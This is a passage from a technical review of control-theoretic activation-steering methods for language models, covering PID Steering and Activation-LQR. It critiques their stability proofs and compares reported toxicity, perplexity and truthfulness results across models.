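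The controller is more clearly useful when the target changes during a piece. In one test, it raised the pitch of low-pitched pieces to 69.6 semitones and then steered them back down. The controller overshot, and the pieces ended at 50.2, more than seven semitones below the 57.7 of unsteered pieces. When the experimenters switched the steering off instead, the pitch stayed at 68.9. High notes already in the piece lead the model to write more high notes, so the effect lasts after steering stops.

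At least one similar controller exists for language models. Bharadwaj's STU-PID (2025) aims to shorten a model's reasoning by adjusting steering strength as the model reasons. Its feedback signal is a classifier's estimate of how redundant the recent reasoning is.

### Delay and sampling noise

Controllers that measure the generated text react with a delay, because a classifier usually needs several words to detect redundant reasoning or a toxic reply. Its output therefore reflects steering decisions made some tokens earlier.

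To see the effect of this delay, suppose the measured property equals the steering strength from d tokens earlier, and the controller changes the strength at each token by g times the error:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + g (target − λ(t−d))

Without a delay, the strength settles at the target for any gain g between 0 and 2. A delay of one token lowers the upper limit to 1, a delay of ten lowers it to about 0.15, and a delay of twenty lowers it to about 0.08. Above the limit, the controller keeps correcting errors that it has already fixed, and the strength swings more and more widely around the target.

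Random sampling adds noise to the measurements, since the same strength produces different words each time. If each reading has independent noise with standard deviation σ and there is no delay, the strength eventually fluctuates with a standard deviation of σ√(g/(2 − g)). This is 0.58σ for g = 0.5 and 0.23σ for g = 0.1. The lower gain suppresses more noise but needs about seven tokens to halve an error, while the higher gain needs one. Averaging the readings over a longer stretch of text also reduces the noise, but it increases the delay. A derivative term amplifies the noise, because the difference between two readings is noisier than either one.

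At least in music, correcting less often may work nearly as well as correcting at every token. *Closing the Loop* compared updating λ at every step with updating it every 4, 8 or 16 steps, and the results for note length hardly changed.

Sampling noise also has lasting effects. In the heater example, the effect of a brief draught fades, but a sampled token stays in the text and influences every later one. Forecasts therefore have to account for what the model might sample. RE-Control's value function averages over the possible continuations, so a state can have a high value even if a rare continuation is disastrous. For example, a state whose continuations all score 0.8 has the same value as one where nine in ten continuations score 1 and the tenth scores −1.

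Karnik and Bansal avoid the problem by assuming that the model always selects the most likely token, so each state has only one future. With sampling, a worst-case forecast must include every token the model might select. Unless the decoder excludes unlikely tokens, nearly every state would count as unsafe, so any useful guarantee about sampled text has to be a probability. Even a small risk per token adds up. If each token has a 0.1% chance of turning a response harmful, a 500-token response has a 39% chance of turning harmful.

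## What the stability and tracking theorems prove

Guarantees should be easier to prove for activations than for a whole response, because generating a response involves random sampling and a single pass through the layers does not. Nguyen and colleagues give stability theorems for PID Steering, and Skifstad and colleagues bound the tracking error of Activation-LQR. The theorem for proportional control is sound. The theorem for PI control rests on a sign error and is false in general, the overshoot theorem has a counterexample, and the LQR bound applies to a different controller from the one that steers the model.

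### Input-to-state stability

Engineers usually want an error to shrink to zero, but that is too much to ask if something disturbs the system at every step. Input-to-state stability (ISS) is a weaker requirement. A system has this property if

‖e(k)‖ ≤ β(‖e(0)‖, k) + γ(w_max)

where ‖e(k)‖ is the length of the error vector at step k and w_max is the length of the largest disturbance. The function β covers the effect of the starting error and fades to zero as k grows. The function γ is zero when there are no disturbances and increases with their size.

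The heater under proportional control has this property. The effect of the room's starting temperature fades, however cold it was, and a ten-degree change in the outdoor temperature changes the final room temperature by only two degrees.

ISS doesn't require β to fade quickly or γ to be small, and the error in a transformer is almost automatically bounded anyway. Each layer normalizes the activation before attention and the MLP process it, which limits how much the layer can add to the residual stream. If the steering vectors are also bounded, the error stays bounded over a few dozen layers, whatever rule computes the vectors. An ISS guarantee is therefore useful only if it comes with numbers for β and γ.

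### Proportional control

Let e(k) be the average error over the training pairs, which follows the linear model e(k+1) = A(k)(e(k) − u(k)) + w(k). With the proportional input u(k) = K_p e(k), this becomes

e(k+1) = (1 − K_p) A(k) e(k) + w(k)

Suppose that no layer's average Jacobian stretches a vector by more than a factor of M. Each layer then multiplies the old error by at most q = M|1 − K_p|, and adding up the disturbances gives

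‖e(k)‖ ≤ qᵏ ‖e(0)‖ + w_max / (1 − q)

If q is below 1, the first term fades and the second stays bounded, so the system is ISS. The condition q < 1 is the same as

1 − 1/M < K_p < 1 + 1/M

The gain must lie between 0.5 and 1.5 for M = 2, and between 0.9 and 1.1 for M = 10. The published K_i intervals imply an M of about 4.3 for Gemma-2-9B-it, which gives a range of 0.77 to 1.23, and about 7.4 for Gemma-2-2B, which gives a range of 0.86 to 1.14.

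A gain outside the range may still work, because M describes the worst direction at the worst layer. In the toxicity sweep on Gemma-2-2B, a small derivative term kept the scores from degrading even at K_p = 0, far below 0.86.

The factor q is smallest at K_p = 1, where it is zero and the error at each layer equals the disturbance from the layer before. A gain of 1 adds the full difference in means, so under this theory the best proportional controller is the existing method Mean-AcT.

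The gain that removes the starting error fastest doesn't necessarily leave the smallest error. In the scalar example with A = 0.9 and w = 0.2, a gain of 1 leaves an error of 0.2, while a gain of 1.5 leaves 0.2 / 1.45, or about 0.14. The higher gain overcorrects at every layer, which offsets part of a constant disturbance.

Calculating the bound also requires w_max, the bound on the disturbance w. The disturbance comes from differences between prompts, which a shared correction cannot reduce. A layer that stretches some vectors sevenfold may stretch these differences just as much. The bound on w is therefore an assumption about the model and the prompts, which the controller does not enforce.

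### The sign error in the PI proof

A PI controller also uses the accumulated error s(k), which starts at zero:

s(k+1) = s(k) + e(k)

e(k+1) = A(k) [(1 − K_p) e(k) − K_i s(k)] + w(k)

Nguyen and colleagues claim that this system is ISS whenever q + M K_i < 1. Their proof replaces both equations with inequalities between lengths. Leaving out the disturbances, these are

‖e(k+1)‖ ≤ q ‖e(k)‖ + M K_i ‖s(k)‖

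‖s(k+1)‖ ≤ ‖e(k)‖ + ‖s(k)‖

The coefficients form a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (q, M K_i) and (1, 1). If both eigenvalues of this matrix are smaller than 1 in size, the two lengths must shrink. The eigenvalues solve

(λ − q)(λ − 1) − M K_i = 0

which expands to

λ² − (1 + q)λ + q − M K_i = 0

The printed proof has q + M K_i at the end, but this should be q − M K_i. With that correction, the left side equals −M K_i at λ = 1, which is negative whenever K_i is positive. The left side is positive for large λ, so it must be zero at some λ above 1. The matrix therefore always has an eigenvalue above 1, and the inequalities allow the error to grow.

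At the recommended setting, where q = 0 and M K_i = 1/4, this eigenvalue is 1.21, so the supposed bound would grow more than a hundredfold over the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. The version Nguyen and colleagues published at ICLR 2026 contains the same error.

This argument fails for every choice of constants. An integral term works because the controller subtracts the accumulated error, but replacing every term by its length discards the minus sign, so the accumulated sum in the second inequality cannot shrink.

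### A counterexample, and a case where the claim holds

A claim can be true even if its proof fails, but this one isn't. Let the activation be a single number, with A = −0.5 at every layer, K_p = 1, K_i = 1 and no disturbance. Then q = 0 and M = 0.5, so q + M K_i = 0.5 and the condition holds. The eigenvalues of the actual system solve λ² − λ − 0.5 = 0, and one of them is about 1.37. The error then develops as follows:

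| Layer | Unsteered | PI control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.38 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 4.78 |

Without steering, the error would die out. The controller makes it grow because the layer reverses the sign of every correction, so the accumulated error pushes the activation further from its target. Any positive K_i has this effect when A is a negative constant. With a small gain, though, a real network may be too shallow for the growth to matter. At K_i = 0.05, the error in this example reaches only 0.04 by layer 26.

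If A is a positive constant, the condition does guarantee stability. Write m for A(1 − K_p). The eigenvalues of the actual system solve

λ² − (1 + m)λ + m + A K_i = 0

This is the polynomial in the printed proof, with m in place of q and A in place of M, so the sign error produces the right equation for this special case. Both roots are smaller than 1 in size if three conditions hold:

- At λ = 1, the left side must be positive. It equals A K_i, which is positive when A and K_i are.
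- At λ = −1, it must also be positive. It equals 2(1 + m) + A K_i, and m is greater than −1 because q is below 1.
- The constant term m + A K_i must lie between −1 and 1, which follows from q + M K_i < 1.

With K_p = 1, the recommended gain, the claim extends to a positive A that varies between layers. Let g(k) = A(k) K_i, and suppose that g(k) stays between two fixed values inside the range from 0 to 1. Let the size of two successive sums, s(k−1) and s(k), be the larger of their absolute values if they have the same sign, and the total of their absolute values if they have opposite signs. This size never increases from one layer to the next, and it falls by at least a fixed proportion every three layers, so the accumulated sum and the error both decay to zero.

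Residual connections make a positive A plausible. A layer adds its output to its input, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a matrix G that describes the addition. For a unit direction v,

vᵀAv = 1 + vᵀGv

This quantity is negative only if the layer's own addition more than cancels an error along v. It is positive in every direction if G is small. But G can't be small everywhere in these models, because for the Jacobian to stretch some vector by a factor of 7.4, G has to stretch that vector by at least 6.4.

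Nguyen and colleagues report that vᵀAv was never negative in practice when v was the direction of the initial error. They consider this consistent with the positive cosine similarities that Vu and Nguyen found between layers. But they observed this only for that direction, and they use it in the overshoot analysis but don't make it a condition of the stability claim.

Even if vᵀAv were positive in every direction, the condition q + M K_i < 1 would not guarantee stability. Suppose each layer rotates a two-dimensional error by 45 degrees without changing its length. Then vᵀAv is 0.71 for every unit vector v, and M is 1. With K_p = 1 and K_i = 0.9, the condition holds, yet the error grows by about 19% per layer. This happens because the accumulated sum points in the direction of past errors, and the layer rotates the correction before it reaches the next layer. Stability in this example requires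 K_i below about 0.52.

#### The error that remains under stable PI control

If a PI loop is stable and the Jacobian A and disturbance w settle to constants, the average error goes to zero as long as A can produce a correction in the direction of w. This is the advantage of PI over proportional control. In the proposition by Nguyen and colleagues, any remaining error comes from the part of w that A can't reproduce. The comments after their proof add a second source of error. If A or w changes from layer to layer, the accumulated sum of errors always lags behind the change.

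The second source is probably the more important one. If the Jacobian is invertible, the controller can make a correction in any direction, so the only remaining error comes from changes between layers. An integral term can make this error worse. In the scalar example with A = 0.9 and K_p = 1, if the disturbance oscillates with a period of eight layers, adding K_i = 0.3 makes the error about 45% larger than under proportional control alone.

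### The derivative term and the overshoot theorem

The stability theorem for PID control states that if q + M K_i < 1, some positive K_d keeps the full system ISS. A stable linear system stays stable under a sufficiently small change, so the conclusion holds whenever the PI loop is stable. But Nguyen and colleagues rely on the faulty proposition to show that the PI loop is stable.

The proof also gives an upper limit on K_d, but computing it requires a matrix that certifies the stability of the PI loop. For any such matrix, the limit is below 0.58/M, which is about 0.13 for Gemma-2-9B-it and 0.08 for Gemma-2-2B. The useful K_d values in the sweeps, 0.01 to 0.05, are below both bounds, but the actual limit could be much lower.

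Nguyen and colleagues analyze overshoot by following the component of the average error along the initial error. Overshoot occurs when this component becomes negative. They treat this component as a separate scalar system, which omits the influence of errors in other directions. This is exact only if the layers don't turn errors perpendicular to the initial error into errors along it.

Without disturbances, they find that the first overshoot under PI control is at most

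M K_i [1/(1 − q) + 1/(1 − q)²] × (initial error)

At the recommended gains, with q = 0 and M K_i = 1/4, the upper limit on overshoot is half the initial error. A scalar plant with A = M overshoots by a quarter of the initial error. The paper concludes that a higher integral gain causes a larger overshoot, but the result shows only that it raises the upper limit.

They also write that the bound increases as q decreases, but at a fixed K_i it decreases. The statement is true for their fastest setting because K_i rises as q falls in that setting. In the earlier scalar example, raising K_p from 0.5 to 1 at the same K_i reduced the overshoot from 0.43 to 0.12.

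According to the second PID theorem, adding a derivative term never increases the first overshoot. The proof compares the step that leads to the lowest error with and without the derivative term. While the error is falling, the derivative term weakens the correction, so the error after this step is less negative. But the proof uses the same current error and accumulated sum in both calculations. The derivative term also acts at every earlier layer, so both quantities would already differ by the time the error reaches its lowest point.

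The earlier steps can reverse the result. Take A = 1, K_p = 0.2, K_i = 0.02, no disturbance and an initial error of 1:

| | PI | PID with K_d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated error at layer 8 | 3.50 | 3.72 |
| Lowest error | −0.245 | −0.252 |
| Layer of the lowest error | 15 | 16 |

This example satisfies all the conditions. The value of q + M K_i is 0.82, and the error falls steadily until its lowest point. The theorem also relies on a limit for K_d,

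K_d ≤ (1 − q) / ((R − 1) M)

where R is the largest ratio of one error to the next before the lowest point. Here R is 2.72, so the limit is 0.116.

The increase in overshoot is small, but the theorem rules out any increase. As with the heater, the slower early correction lets more error accumulate. In the other scalar example, with K_p = 0.5 and K_i = 0.3, a derivative term reduced the overshoot slightly. A user therefore can't rely on the theorem to predict whether a derivative term will raise or lower the overshoot for given gains.

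### Curved layers

All these results rely on a linear approximation of each layer. The approximation error is roughly proportional to the squared distance between a steered source activation and its target. Nguyen and colleagues add this error to the disturbance w and argue that the theorems still hold as long as w stays bounded.

The argument that the remainder stays bounded is circular. It relies on a stable loop to keep the errors bounded, but the proof of stability assumes a bounded disturbance. A sound version would first show that errors below some threshold stay below it.

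Nguyen and colleagues also observe that, under proportional control near K_p = 1, the remainder depends mainly on how far each prompt is from the average. The shared correction does not change this distance, so a better controller of this kind would not make the linear model more accurate for unusual prompts.

### Settling in a network of ordinary depth

Nguyen and colleagues recorded the average error inside two networks under P, PI and PID control, using the sequential form. One was a randomly initialized 150-layer Llama 3 network, and the other was the trained model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. At each measurement point, they computed the dot product of the current and initial average errors.

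The paper describes the curves as textbook behaviour. Under proportional control, the value fell and then levelled off above zero. Under PI control, it dropped far below zero before returning. Under PID control, it dipped less and ended near zero.

In Nguyen and colleagues' plots, the vertical axis for the random network runs from −0.2 to 0.6. For Qwen, the axis labels run from 0 to 0.01, which leaves little room for a deep negative dip. The large overshoot therefore seems to come from the random network.

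That network is unusually favourable to an integral term. Its layers all have random weights drawn from the same distribution, so their Jacobians and disturbances should be statistically alike. The layers of a trained model perform different functions, so there is less reason to expect w to settle. The random network also has about four times as many layers as Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36.

The dot product can be zero even when the error is large. If the initial error is (1, 0) and the current one is (0, 5), their dot product is zero although the error is five times as long as before. In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product could approach zero just because the error has changed direction. Plotting the length of the error as well would show whether it has shrunk.

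A second pair of plots, also from a random network, shows the same dot product against the accumulated error. The vertical axis reaches 1.6 for PI and only 0.08 for PID. Both runs should start at the same height, the squared length of the initial error. Either the initial errors differed or the PID plot omits the first layers, so comparing the overshoots in these plots would be unsafe.

In a model of ordinary depth, the integral term may not settle before the last layer. The recommended K_i is 1/(4M), which is 0.034 for Gemma-2-2B. Once the sum has built up, the error falls by roughly half at each layer in a direction that the layers stretch by the full factor M, but it takes about 19 layers to halve in a direction where A = 1. If proportional control with a gain of 1 would leave a steady-state error of 1 in that second direction, adding the recommended integral term still leaves an error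 of about 0.4 at layer 26.

The gain sweeps don't test whether the loop becomes unstable beyond the calculated limits either, because Nguyen and colleagues chose K_i values within those limits on both Gemma models. For a direction with A = 1, the limit at K_p = 1 would be K_i = 1, more than seven times the limit they give for Gemma-2-2B.

### The tracking bound for Activation-LQR

Skifstad and colleagues start from a nominal trajectory z̄(k), the average target activation at each layer. Let δ(k) be the deviation z(k) − z̄(k) of the current prompt. They assume full-state feedback, u(k) = −K(k)δ(k), which responds to every component of the deviation. The deviation then follows

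δ(k+1) = (A(k) − K(k)) δ(k) + ρ(k) − ε(k)

The remainder ρ(k) is the error of the linear approximation, and its length is at most L(k)‖δ(k)‖²/2, where L(k) measures how strongly the layer curves. The term ε(k) arises because running a layer on averaged activations gives a different result from averaging the layer's outputs.

Let Φ(k, i) be the product of the matrices A − K from layer i to layer k − 1. Applying the equation repeatedly and taking lengths gives

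‖δ(k)‖ ≤ ‖Φ(k, 1)‖ ‖δ(1)‖ + Σ_{i<k} ‖Φ(k, i+1)‖ (‖ε(i)‖ + L(i) ‖δ(i)‖² / 2)

The bound on the deviation at layer k depends on the squared deviations at all earlier layers. With deviations measured during the run, the formula can explain an error only after it has happened. Predicting the error requires starting from δ(1) and using the bound at each layer to compute the bound at the next layer.

A scalar example shows what can happen. Suppose that the controller halves the deviation at each layer, with L = 1. The predicted bound b then follows

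b(k+1) = 0.5 b(k) + ε + 0.5 b(k)²

With ε = 0.1, the bound settles at 0.28 if the starting deviation is below 0.72 and grows without limit if it is above. If ε exceeds 0.125, the bound grows without limit from every starting point. A useful guarantee therefore requires small starting deviations and accurate values of L and ε, as well as good feedback gains.

#### How the constants were estimated

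Skifstad and colleagues estimated L on Gemma-2-2B. They sampled nominal trajectories, tracked each one on a random prompt with the LQR controller, and recorded the remainder ρ and the deviation δ at every layer. They then computed 2‖ρ‖/‖δ‖² for each layer of each run and used the largest value as the estimate. The resulting bound held at all layers in a check with 10 runs.

If the estimates and the check used the same runs, the bound had to hold, because no remainder could exceed a limit computed from it. A check on new runs would be informative but limited. If 11 prompts are drawn at random from the same source, the last has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding the maximum of the first 10 at any given layer. The overall bound could still hold, because it has slack elsewhere, but the estimate is not a worst case. Skifstad and colleagues mention existing methods that produce a probabilistic overestimate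 of L.

They also measured length in a norm derived from the matrices A − K and divided both the error and the bound by the average activation size. This makes layers comparable, but it doesn't directly give the error in the feature the user wants to control.

#### Similar Jacobians

Skifstad and colleagues checked whether one set of gains can serve all prompts by measuring the pairwise similarity, from 0 to 1, of 50 Jacobians from each layer of Gemma-2-2B. Similarity reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers. It was more consistent when all the prompts concerned the same concept, but was still only about 0.5 in the middle layers.

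Their score compares the directions and sizes of the Jacobians' large outputs but ignores which inputs produce them. Suppose one Jacobian maps (1, 0) to (2, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1), while another rotates its input by 90 degrees and then applies the first. The two would have a similarity of 1, yet the second maps (1, 0) to (0, 1). Control depends on what output a given correction produces, so a better test would apply the same correction on different prompts and compare the outputs.

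#### Full-state feedback and the deployed controller

The tracking theorem assumes a controller that responds to the whole deviation. The deployed controller measures only the feature strength, vᵀz, and adds (β* − vᵀz)Kv. Each layer therefore multiplies a deviation by A − K v vᵀ instead of the A − K in the theorem.

The two matrices can behave very differently. Suppose v = (1, 0) and every layer multiplies the first coordinate by 0.9 and the second by 1.5. With Q = R = 1 and many layers, the LQR gains are about 0.54 and 1.09. Full-state feedback reduces the two multipliers to 0.36 and 0.41, so all deviations shrink. The deployed controller also reduces the first multiplier to 0.36 but leaves the second at 1.5. After ten layers, a deviation in the second coordinate has grown 58-fold, whereas the theorem's matrix A − K would have shrunk it almost to zero.

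However, full-state feedback would be a poor way to steer a language model, because it would pull every prompt's activations towards the same average and erase what distinguishes one prompt from another. The deployed controller avoids this by not acting on the other directions, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Skifstad and colleagues derive a second bound, for the feature strength itself, by taking the component of δ along v. This has a further gap, since

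vᵀz − β* = vᵀδ + (vᵀz̄ − β*)

The bound covers only the first term on the right. The second term is zero only if the nominal activation has exactly the target strength, which the formula β* = λμ doesn't ensure. In the earlier example with averages of 10 and 14, following the nominal trajectory perfectly would leave the feature's strength 10 above its setpoint of 4.

A bound that fits the deployed controller is easy to derive. Let α(k) be the feature error β*(k) − v(k)ᵀz(k). In the linear model,

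α(k+1) = g(k) α(k) + d(k), with g(k) = v(k+1)ᵀ (A(k) − K(k)) v(k)

The term d(k) contains everything else, namely the influence of other features, inconsistencies between the targets at successive layers, and curvature. If |g(k)| never exceeds some g below 1 and |d(k)| never exceeds d_max, then

|α(k)| ≤ gᵏ |α(0)| + d_max / (1 − g)

In the earlier example, g is 0.36 for both prompts, and d is −0.2 for prompt A and 0.8 for prompt B. The errors settle at −0.31 and 1.25, which match the calculated strengths of 4.31 and 2.75. PID Steering gives the same kind of guarantee for proportional control, but the guarantee here covers a single feature on an individual prompt. A user could estimate d_max on held-out prompts, though the same caveat about sampled maxima applies.

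### From bounded activations to text

All these bounds concern activations. The PID Steering theorems cover the average error over the training pairs, which could be zero even if individual prompts had large errors that cancelled out. LiSeCo's guarantee applies to each prompt, but it limits only a probe's score.

In principle, a bound at the last layer could constrain the text the model generates. The model uses the final activation to compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, then converts these scores into probabilities. If a controller guaranteed that every logit stayed within η of its value in a reference model known to be safe, the probability of any next token would differ from the reference model's by at most a factor of e^(2η).

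This factor compounds with each token. Keeping the probability of any particular 100-token response within a factor of 7.4 of the reference would require every logit to stay within 0.01 of its reference value at every token. None of the theorems gives a value for η, and an average target activation is not a reference model that produces text anyone could check.

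## Measured results of the controllers compared

The controllers offer no guarantees about the text itself, so the choice between them has to rest on experiments. Most of the evidence comes from two papers. Nguyen and colleagues found that PID Steering did better than the proportional methods it extends. Skifstad and colleagues later tested PID Steering as a baseline for Setpoint-PID and Activation-LQR, and found no consistent advantage.

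### The common tests

Both papers measure toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings with toxicity scores. The experimenters draw 1,000 openings at random, let the model continue them, and report the percentage of continuations that a classifier labels toxic. The classifier is a version of RoBERTa, a small language model. A score of 0.5% means five toxic continuations.

A model that produces only gibberish would also get a low toxicity score, so both papers check for other damage. Mistral-7B computes the perplexity of the steered text. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and guessing among the four options scores about 25%. Skifstad and colleagues also report the shares of distinct words and word pairs, which fall when text becomes repetitive.

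TruthfulQA contains 817 questions, many of which are easy to answer with a popular misconception. One judge model classifies each answer as true or false, and another classifies it as informative or uninformative. The score is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative answers, so a model that answers every question with "I have no comment" scores poorly even though none of its answers is false.

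### PID Steering against Mean-AcT

The strongest proportional baseline in the toxicity test is sequential Mean-AcT, and PID-AcT is PID Steering built on top of it. Nguyen and colleagues ran each method ten times and also had Llama-3-8B-Instruct judge the continuations:

| Model | Method | Toxic, classifier (%) | Toxic, Llama judge (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Unsteered | 4.17 ± 0.32 | 13.42 ± 1.08 | 6.68 | 53.1 |
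| Gemma-2-2B | Mean-AcT | 0.68 ± 0.21 | 3.23 ± 0.44 | 6.97 ± 0.74 | 51.8 ± 0.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | PID-AcT | 0.51 ± 0.21 | 2.90 ± 0.55 | 7.02 ± 0.65 | 51.3 ± 0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Unsteered | 5.80 | 15.00 | 5.68 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Mean-AcT | 1.21 ± 0.41 | 5.09 ± 0.64 | 5.71 ± 0.33 | 64.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | PID-AcT | 0.72 ± 0.49 | 4.36 ± 0.81 | 6.08 ± 0.37 | 64.5 ± 0.4 |

PID-AcT has lower toxicity than Mean-AcT in all four comparisons, with little harm to perplexity or MMLU. Most of the reduction comes from the proportional part, though. Measured by the classifier, Mean-AcT alone achieves 95% of PID-AcT's improvement on Gemma-2-2B and 90% on Llama-3-8B.

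The spreads of the two methods overlap, but the difference between them could still be real. If toxic continuations are rare random events, a count that averages five should vary by about √5, or 2.2 texts, from run to run. This is close to the reported spread of 0.21 points, so the spreads are probably standard deviations between single runs. The standard error of a ten-run average is smaller than that by a factor of √10. If so, PID-AcT's lead is about 1.8 standard errors on Gemma-2-2B, just short of the usual threshold of 2, and about 2.4 on Llama-3-8B.

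A third judge, the 72-billion-parameter model QVQ, labelled 3.40 ± 0.04% of PID-AcT's texts toxic on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 3.70 ± 0.14% for Mean-AcT. These results may look far more certain because QVQ scored a single set of continuations repeatedly. In that case, its spread reflects only how consistently it judges the same text. A spread of 0.04 points would require nearly the same number of toxic texts in all ten runs, while the Llama judge's count varied by five or six.

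The choice of gains could also account for part of PID-AcT's lead. If Nguyen and colleagues used their gain sweep to pick the best combination on the test prompts, chance would favour PID-AcT, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be below its true value. Among ten equally good settings with ten runs each, the lowest-scoring setting would be about 0.1 points below its true value, more than half of the 0.17-point lead.

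### Image styles

Nguyen and colleagues also steered FLUX.1-Schnell, an open text-to-image model that needs only four denoising steps. They computed vectors from 2,048 image captions with and without added phrases for a cyberpunk or steampunk style, then generated images for 512 other captions at steering strengths from 0 to 1. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate how strongly each image showed the style and how well it still matched the original caption.

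The style became more pronounced as the strength rose. At strengths between 0.4 and 0.8, PID-AcT produced a more pronounced style than Mean-AcT, but its images matched the captions slightly less well.

A stronger intervention would have this effect with any controller, and the integral term makes the intervention stronger. Comparing the controllers at equal caption fit would show whether PID-AcT produces more style for the same loss of content.

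### The rerun on more models

Skifstad and colleagues repeated the toxicity test with five runs of 1,000 prompts on models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the table, the first number is the percentage of toxic continuations and the number in parentheses is the perplexity:

| Model | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | PID-AcT | Setpoint-PID | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40 (8.9) | 0.18 (31.9) | 1.50 (12.7) | 0.04 (192.0) | 0.04 (11.9) |
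| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 (9.0) | 0.50 (8.7) | 0.86 (8.2) | 0.80 (11.7) | 0.18 (12.3) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 (9.0) | 0.04 (23.0) | 0.34 (12.7) | 0.66 (375.9) | 0.12 (22.4) |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 (6.7) | 0.72 (7.9) | 0.70 (7.6) | 0.66 (8.1) | 0.12 (8.4) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26 (8.3) | 0.78 (8.0) | 0.96 (7.9) | 0.20 (8.8) | 0.14 (9.9) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 (8.3) | 3.64 (10.0) | 3.52 (9.0) | 0.60 (8.2) | 0.12 (9.0) |
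| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 (8.6) | – | – | 0.28 (8.9) | 0.22 (8.8) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64 (7.7) | – | – | 2.32 (6.7) | 1.12 (7.9) |

MMLU hardly moved. On the seven models up to 32 billion parameters, each of these methods stayed within 1.4 points of the unsteered score.

On Gemma-2-2B, the order of the two sequential methods is now reversed, with toxicity at 0.50 ± 0.24% for Mean-AcT and 0.86 ± 0.36% for PID-AcT. On Llama-3-8B they are tied. Of the six models tested with both methods, Mean-AcT has lower toxicity on four, but PID-AcT has lower perplexity on all six. On Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B, Mean-AcT's very low toxicity came with a perplexity of 23 or more and far fewer distinct word pairs, both signs of oversteering. PID-AcT may just have run at a milder setting on those two models.

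The Gemma-2-2B reversal is about 1.9 standard errors, so it is no more certain than the original lead. But chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement between the two papers. PID-AcT was 0.17 points better in one and 0.36 points worse in the other, a difference of 0.53 points, or about 2.5 standard errors. The setup or the tuning probably differed.

On Qwen-2.5-14B, the two sequential methods, Mean-AcT and PID-AcT, both produced slightly more toxicity than the unsteered model. Linear-AcT, which also fits its corrections to source and target examples, reduced toxicity to 0.78% on the same model without a noticeable loss on MMLU. A bad setting or a software fault in Mean-AcT therefore seems at least as likely as a real limit of the method, and either could also affect PID-AcT, which builds on it. Oddly, the two sequential methods also have the same reported MMLU score and spread, 78.46 ±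 1.01.

### Setpoint-PID and Activation-LQR

Setpoint-PID and PID-AcT had almost equal toxicity on the two models that Nguyen and colleagues had used (0.80% against 0.86% on one, and 0.66% against 0.70% on the other). Setpoint-PID did much better on Gemma-2-9B, with 0.20% against 0.96%, or about 10 toxic texts in 5,000 against 48. Its lead on Qwen-2.5-14B is even larger but harder to interpret, because both sequential methods failed on that model.

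Setpoint-PID severely degraded the text generated by the two smallest Llama and Qwen models. On Qwen-2.5-3B, perplexity rose from about 9 to 376, which means the output was nearly incoherent. The other two quality measures did not reflect this. MMLU accuracy stayed at 66.9%, presumably because a multiple-choice answer requires so little text, and the share of distinct word pairs rose from 0.67 to 0.84, which counts as an improvement.

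Perplexity can also improve when the writing gets worse. On Llama-3.1-70B, Setpoint-PID lowered it from 7.7 to 6.7, but the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.77 to 0.61. The text had probably become repetitive and therefore easier to predict.

Activation-LQR had the lowest toxicity, or tied for it, on seven of the eight models. Most of these leads are much too large to be explained by chance, unlike the differences between PID-AcT and Mean-AcT. On Llama-3-8B, for example, Activation-LQR produced about 6 toxic texts in 5,000 (0.12%), while each of the other three steering methods in the table produced at least 33. At readable perplexity, Setpoint-PID came close enough for chance to explain the gap only on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and Gemma-2-9B.

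Skifstad and colleagues reduced toxicity by a factor of 17 to 43 on the four models in their main toxicity table, and by a factor of 5 on Llama-3.1-70B. Perplexity rose by 37% on Gemma-2-2B and more than doubled on Qwen-2.5-3B, an exception they cannot explain. They describe the results somewhat more favourably, as a reduction by a factor of roughly 30 to more than 50 with minimal increases in perplexity. They called the results state of the art in their preprint but dropped that claim from their ICML 2026 abstract.

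The reduction carried over to Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments. With vectors from RealToxicityPrompts, Activation-LQR lowered toxicity on Jigsaw prompts from 7.18% to 0.24% for Llama-3-8B and from 3.44% to zero for Gemma-2-9B. This test didn't include any rival methods, so it doesn't show whether Activation-LQR transfers better than they do.

#### Is planning responsible?

Skifstad and colleagues say Activation-LQR balances toxicity and perplexity better because it penalizes large interventions. The main comparison can't establish that the penalty is the reason, because it gives results at only one strength per method. Setpoint-PID's strength was clearly too high on the two smallest Llama and Qwen models, and a lower one might have produced readable text with somewhat more toxicity.

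A smaller test on highly toxic prompts ran each controller at several strengths. At settings with similar toxicity, the better controller depended on the model. On Qwen-2.5-3B, Activation-LQR had less toxicity (4.2% against 4.7%) and more distinct word pairs (0.63 against 0.58). On Gemma-2-9B, Setpoint-PID did better on both toxicity (1.0% against 1.5%) and distinct word pairs (0.63 against 0.56). The test doesn't include perplexity, so some of the varied text may have been nonsense.

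### Truthfulness

The truthfulness runs cost some models much more of their general ability. The first number is the TruthfulQA score and the number in parentheses is MMLU, both in percent. ODESteer, the barrier-function method, was the strongest of the other baselines:

| Model | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | PID-AcT | ODESteer | Setpoint-PID | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.2 (29.6) | 44.9 (33.7) | 48.2 (32.9) | 51.3 (26.9) | 58.1 (31.3) | 58.0 (29.8) |
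| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 (51.9) | 50.1 (55.5) | 58.1 (53.2) | 63.5 (52.9) | 58.3 (50.8) | 67.8 (48.8) |
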